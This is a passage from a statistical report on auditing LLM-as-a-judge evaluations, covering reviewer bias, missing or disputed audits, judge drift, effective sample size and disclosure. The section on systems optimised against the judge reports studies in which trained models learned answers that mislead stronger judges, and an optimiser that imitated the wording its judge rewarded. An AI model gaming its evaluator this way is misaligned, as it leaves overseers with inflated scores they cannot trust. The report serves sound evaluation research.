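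Counting audits by stratum doesn't reveal that reviewers swapped long transcripts for shorter ones, since they still return 211 unsure transcripts. The evaluator has to compare actual and expected counts for features that the quotas ignore, such as length, task type and date. With coin-flip audits, the expected count in any group is the sum of its audit probabilities πᵢ, and the standard deviation is √Σπᵢ(1 − πᵢ). With the fixed quota here, the number of long transcripts has a standard deviation of about 7, so a count of 53 instead of the expected 106 is very unlikely to be chance. If reviewers swapped only a tenth of the long transcripts, the count would look normal, but the bias would be only 0.3 points.

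The evaluator can also check the audited sample against the judge's average score over the whole pool, which is known to be 76.0%. The weighted average judge score of the audited transcripts should fall within about 4 points of that figure in 95% of draws.

If reviewers avoided long transcripts but otherwise chose at random, the evaluator can split the unsure group by length afterwards and average the residuals in each part separately. This removes the bias and raises the standard error from 1.18 to 1.28 points. But counts can't reveal selection based on something nobody recorded, such as how interesting a transcript looked. It is safer to have software draw the list and save the random seed, and give reviewers no way to swap cases.

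### Audits that never come back

Suppose experts abandon 30% of the unsure transcripts with a false pass, because the agent's mistake is hard to establish, and 5% of the other unsure ones. Only about 24 of the 211 audits are missing, but averaging the rest gives an estimate of 71.6%. Drawing 24 replacements doesn't correct the error, since experts will abandon the same kinds of transcripts again. Treating the missing audits as never selected, while keeping the original weights, gives a slightly worse estimate of 71.9%, because it assumes that the judge was right about all of them.

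The evaluator can bound the estimate by computing it twice, first with the missing residuals at their lowest possible values and then at their highest. A missing residual is 0 or −1 if the judge passed the transcript, and 0 or +1 if the judge failed it. In the example, the estimate ranges from 69.9% to 72.2%, before allowing for sampling error. Each missing unsure audit adds 0.09 points to the width of this range and each missing confident audit adds 0.28, so the evaluator should try to obtain the missing confident verdicts first.

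Another repair is to pick 12 of the 24 missing audits at random, pay a different expert to complete them, and count each of these verdicts twice. If all 12 are completed, this removes the bias from the missing audits, whatever made the first experts give up.

### Wrong or contested verdicts

Random mistakes by experts bias the estimated pass rate unless passes and fails are equally common. If the true pass rate is 70% and experts get 5% of verdicts wrong at random, they turn 3.5% of the pool from pass to fail and 1.5% from fail to pass, so the estimate falls by 2 points.

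To measure such mistakes, a second expert can repeat a random sample of the audits without seeing the first verdict. Two experts who each make independent mistakes on 5% of transcripts will disagree on 9.5% of them. Settling only the disagreements misses the cases where both are wrong. It is better to apply the residual correction again, treating the first expert as the judge. A more reliable panel re-examines a random sample of audits, including undisputed ones, and the evaluator adds to the estimate the weighted average of the panel's verdict minus the expert's.

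Experts shouldn't see the judge's score either. If they defer to it in a quarter of the cases where they would otherwise disagree, the correction shrinks from −5.6 to −4.2 points. The interval also narrows, because fewer residuals differ from zero. This deference is hard to detect afterwards. Even if the evaluator showed the score to only half of the experts, those experts would disagree with the judge in about 13% of cases and the rest in about 17%, and 500 audits would usually be too few to detect the difference.

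Some transcripts have no single right verdict. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues studied this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), using 11 rating tasks and nine language models as judges. Evaluators usually make each human rater choose one option, then pick the judge that agrees best with those choices. Judges picked this way performed up to 31% worse than judges picked by a method that allows several reasonable answers.

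An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguishes three reasons why human ratings vary. Raters may interpret the task differently, make careless mistakes, or find two answers reasonable but have to choose one. More careful reviewing reduces only the mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. They warn that prediction-powered inference has the same problem because it treats a single human rating as the truth.

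If 1,000 of the 10,000 transcripts could reasonably either pass or fail, telling experts to fail doubtful cases gives a pass rate 10 percentage points lower than telling them to pass them. Which instruction is right can't be settled statistically. The evaluator should choose one before the audits and have experts mark the doubtful cases, so that the report can give both pass rates.

### When the judge or the agent changes

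A judge may change because its provider updates the model or someone edits its prompt. This doesn't bias the residual correction if the log contains the score each transcript actually received and the audits come from the whole pool. The proof of unbiasedness holds even if every transcript has a different judge, as long as each score is fixed without knowledge of the verdict.

The estimate is wrong when the evaluator applies residuals from one judge to scores from another. For example, if a new version of the judge passes 80% of the same transcripts, an evaluator making this mistake subtracts the old version's 5.6 points and gets 74.4%. The same mistake can happen when the evaluator rescores only the audited transcripts. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that even an unchanged judge can give different scores on different runs, so the evaluator should store the original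 scores instead of trying to reproduce them.

The evaluator can repair the estimate without new expert verdicts because the existing ones don't depend on the judge. Rescoring all 10,000 stored transcripts with the new version of the judge costs $100 at one cent each, and the evaluator can then compute new residuals from the old verdicts. The original audit probabilities still apply because they describe how the evaluator drew the sample.

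A newer or larger judge model may be no more accurate than the one it replaces. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, made 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions or sizes of judge models. Only two showed a clear gain in accuracy, both when moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested whether newer judges are stricter, using research proposals that stayed the same while the judge changed. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each one. They distinguish three kinds of change:

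| What changes | Sign | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| The overall level | Scores shift but keep their order | Recalibrate the scores |
| The order | Outputs change places more than they do when the same version scores them twice | Rescore the outputs, or keep the old judge |
| The resolution | Most outputs get the same score | Don't use the new judge |

Zhang and Yang propose first testing a new judge on a few dozen representative cases, using about 200 calls. When they moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the test identified the kind of change but underestimated its size. The new judge was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the test cases and by 0.73 on a larger set. Rescoring the pool and recomputing the residuals removes the bias from all three kinds of change, but a judge that gives nearly everything the same score no longer improves precision.

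In continuous monitoring, a falling score could mean a worse product or a stricter judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes the two using *anchors*, a fixed set of old outputs with human labels. The current judge rescores one anchor at regular intervals, and a betting test tracks the gap between its scores and the labels. A change in the product can't affect this gap. If the anchor alarm goes off before the product alarm or shortly after it, the procedure attributes the drift to the judge.

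The method detected an unannounced switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs. It also correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs in which a stricter prompt had contaminated the product scores. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

An unchanged judge can become less accurate when the product starts generating a different kind of output. Anchors can't show this, so detecting it requires fresh audits.

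If the agent changes midway, random audits still estimate the average over the whole pool, but that average combines results from two versions of the agent. The evaluator should record the agent's version with every transcript and report each version separately. If the audits are split evenly between two versions, each version's estimate has a standard error about 1.4 times as large as the pooled estimate's.

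### Systems optimised against the judge

Old residuals are least trustworthy when developers have used the judge to improve the system. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained language models to earn high scores from smaller judges and checked the results with a stronger one. When the training judge gave scores without reasoning first, its scores kept rising while the stronger judge's scores began to fall. Models trained with reasoning judges scored well with the stronger judge, but partly because they had learned to produce answers that misled it. Such answers also misled GPT-4.1, the default judge for the popular benchmark Arena-Hard. A second automated judge therefore can't replace human audits.

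This can happen without developers intending it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that began imitating the wording its judge rewarded, although nothing had directed it to do so. Rewriting the judge's prompt had limited effect. In six rounds of changes, tested on 54 code repositories with expert labels, agreement rose above its previous limit only when the judge had to write its reasons before its score. Even then, the judge matched the experts' score on only 52% of the repositories.

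Simply picking the version with the best judge score has a similar effect. Suppose a team tries ten equally good prompts, and the judge's bias varies between them with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest-scoring prompt will be overrated by about 4.6 points more than the average prompt.

The only reliable way to check whether an old correction still holds after tuning is to audit random outputs from the final system. Suppose tuning raises the judge's pass rate from 76% to 88% while the true rate stays at 70.4%. The old correction subtracts 5.6 points and gives 82.4%. If the judge now makes false passes on 18.6% of transcripts and false fails on 1%, 100 fresh audits have about an 84% chance of showing that the old correction no longer holds. The evaluator should then replace it with one based on the residuals from the new audits. The developers shouldn't use the audit verdicts to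 tune the system further, because it may improve more on the audited cases than on the rest.

### A few audits with most of the weight

A very uneven audit rule can make an estimate depend on a handful of verdicts. The *effective sample size* measures this with the importance weights w of the audited outputs:

(Σw)² / Σw².

The result equals the number of audits when all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one weight is far larger than the others.

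In the running example, 500 audits have an effective sample size of 500 with proportional quotas, 416 with Neyman quotas and 78 with the overconfident 50/450 split. Neyman quotas still give the smallest standard error of the three, because the formula for effective sample size ignores the residuals. A moderate reduction is therefore harmless, but a drop to 78 suggests that the audit floor is too low.

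The evaluator knows all the weights before seeing any verdict, so the best time to check them and change the rule is before the verdicts come in. Later repairs are worse. For example, capping the weights makes the estimate more stable but biased. Under the overconfident split, a cap of 80 would halve the correction for the confident group and raise the estimate by 1.2 points.

The effective sample size can be high even when the sample is poor. If all 500 audits go to the unsure group, the weights are equal and the effective sample size is 500, but the estimate misses the judge's errors on the confident transcripts.

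Landesberg and Narayan reweighted one language model's old answers to estimate how other models would perform. Adjusting the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the answers to over 80%, but the method still ranked only 47% of model pairs correctly, about the same as guessing. The old answers included too few of the kind the other models would give. Generating new answers and scoring them with a calibrated judge ranked 94% of pairs correctly.

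### Choices made after seeing the results

Any unbiased method in this report can become biased if the evaluator chooses it for its result rather than in advance. Suppose the evaluator draws 500 random audits and computes both the plain average of the verdicts and the fully corrected estimate. Both are unbiased, but the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1.86 points, so reporting the higher one adds about 0.7 points on average. The bias grows with more options, such as different judge weights, different strata or several judges.

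A short plan, written and dated before the first verdict, removes most of this freedom. It should fix the target, the audit rule, the estimator, the number of audits and the treatment of missing or disputed verdicts. Zhang and Yang did this in six stages. Before collecting any judge scores for a stage, they stored digital fingerprints of its settings, prompts and analysis code, so that later edits would be visible. They still made 17 amendments and logged them. An evaluator who has to change the estimator after seeing results can report both versions, or use the new one on a fresh random sample.

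### Judges that are right on average but uninformative

Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, tested 33 judge configurations, each a combination of a model, a prompt and settings. The judges rated AI responses to workplace tasks on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more means usable without edits. People with experience in each occupation had rated the same 4,501 responses and found 61.1% of them acceptable.

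All 33 configurations had a biased average score, and 29 were too harsh. Acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-OSS-120B had the smallest bias in its average score, 0.12 points on the nine-point scale, but it accepted 78.4% of the responses. It gave many responses scores close to 7, so a small shift moved a large share of them across the threshold.

Calibration removed nearly all of the error in the acceptance rate, bringing it within 0.1 percentage points of the workers' rate. But Lyu and Thompson did equally well without a judge, using a constant taken from the workers' ratings. Like a judge that passes every transcript, a constant prediction adds no precision.

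To check whether a judge is informative, an evaluator should measure how much its scores reduce the variance of the residuals on verdicts not used for calibration. In Lyu and Thompson's data, even the best calibrated scores explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. A tuned judge could then reduce the standard error by at most about 4%, and full correction made the estimate up to 1.8 times as variable as one based on human ratings alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends against using a judge whose squared correlation with human ratings is below 0.2.

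The human ratings may be part of the problem. Each response had only one rating, so Lyu and Thompson couldn't tell whether the worker or the judge was responsible for a disagreement. Such noise limits how much of the variation in the ratings any judge's scores can explain, but it wouldn't make the judges systematically harsh.

The choice of judge also depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Lyu and Thompson chose a judge configuration using half of the tasks and tested it on the other half. The average error in the acceptance rate was 5.8 percentage points when they chose the configuration with the closest acceptance rate, 10.5 points when they chose the one that best matched the workers' order of preference, and 17.3 points when they chose the one with the smallest bias in its average score.

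### What to disclose

Other people can recompute an estimate if the evaluator publishes one row for each output in the pool, including unaudited ones. The rows don't need the transcripts themselves, so this is possible even with private data. Each row should contain:

- the stratum and any features used in the audit rule or the prediction model;
- the judge's original score, the judge's version and the prediction used in the estimate;
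- the audit probability, whether the draw selected the output and whether a verdict came back;
- every expert's verdict, including repeats, with a code for each expert;
- the agent's version and any grouping, such as the software repository.

The report also needs to include the target, the dated plan and any changes to it, the method of choosing items for audit, the code, and the instructions to experts. The method of choosing items matters because the variance formula for choosing each item by coin flip differs from the one for filling a fixed quota.

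The evaluator should state what happens when software can't read the judge's answer. Yang and colleagues had two judges debate which of two responses was better. Their program recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict, but didn't log how often this happened. Some pairs of judges became about 30 points more accurate after debating, but Yang and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from unreadable answers.

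Lyu and Thompson's reporting standard adds the full distribution of judge scores, results at several pass thresholds, and a comparison with simple predictors. In their study, a model that used only the words in each response ordered 64.3% of response pairs correctly, compared with 65.8% for the best judge.

### Software

GLIDE, a free Python library described by Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026) in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, can both select the outputs to audit and compute the estimate. It can select outputs uniformly, by stratum, by the judge's uncertainty or by cost. For each output, it returns two of the columns listed above: the audit probability and whether the output was selected. Its estimators include tuned, stratified and importance-weighted corrections. Martinon and colleagues recommend a bootstrap version when there are fewer than 50 human labels in total, or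 in any stratum of a stratified estimate.

Two of GLIDE's defaults need care. Its Neyman option uses the spread of the judge's scores, but residual correction needs the spread of the residuals. In the running example, this gives quotas of 383 and 117 instead of 289 and 211, and raises the standard error from 1.18 to 1.30 points. The uncertainty-based option makes audit probabilities proportional to the numbers the user supplies, so anyone supplying estimated error rates should take their square roots first.

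Evalstats is better suited to comparing several models or prompts on fewer than 100 items. The user supplies a spreadsheet with one row for each item, condition and score, and the package chooses the intervals and tests. It can correct nine common significance tests for judge bias, including rank-based tests. Its paper cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics, so a tool that calculates them automatically could help.

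Neither package can detect whether reviewers swapped cases or saw the judge's score. GLIDE leaves labelling to the user, and evalstats starts from completed results, so the evaluator has to check for both problems separately.
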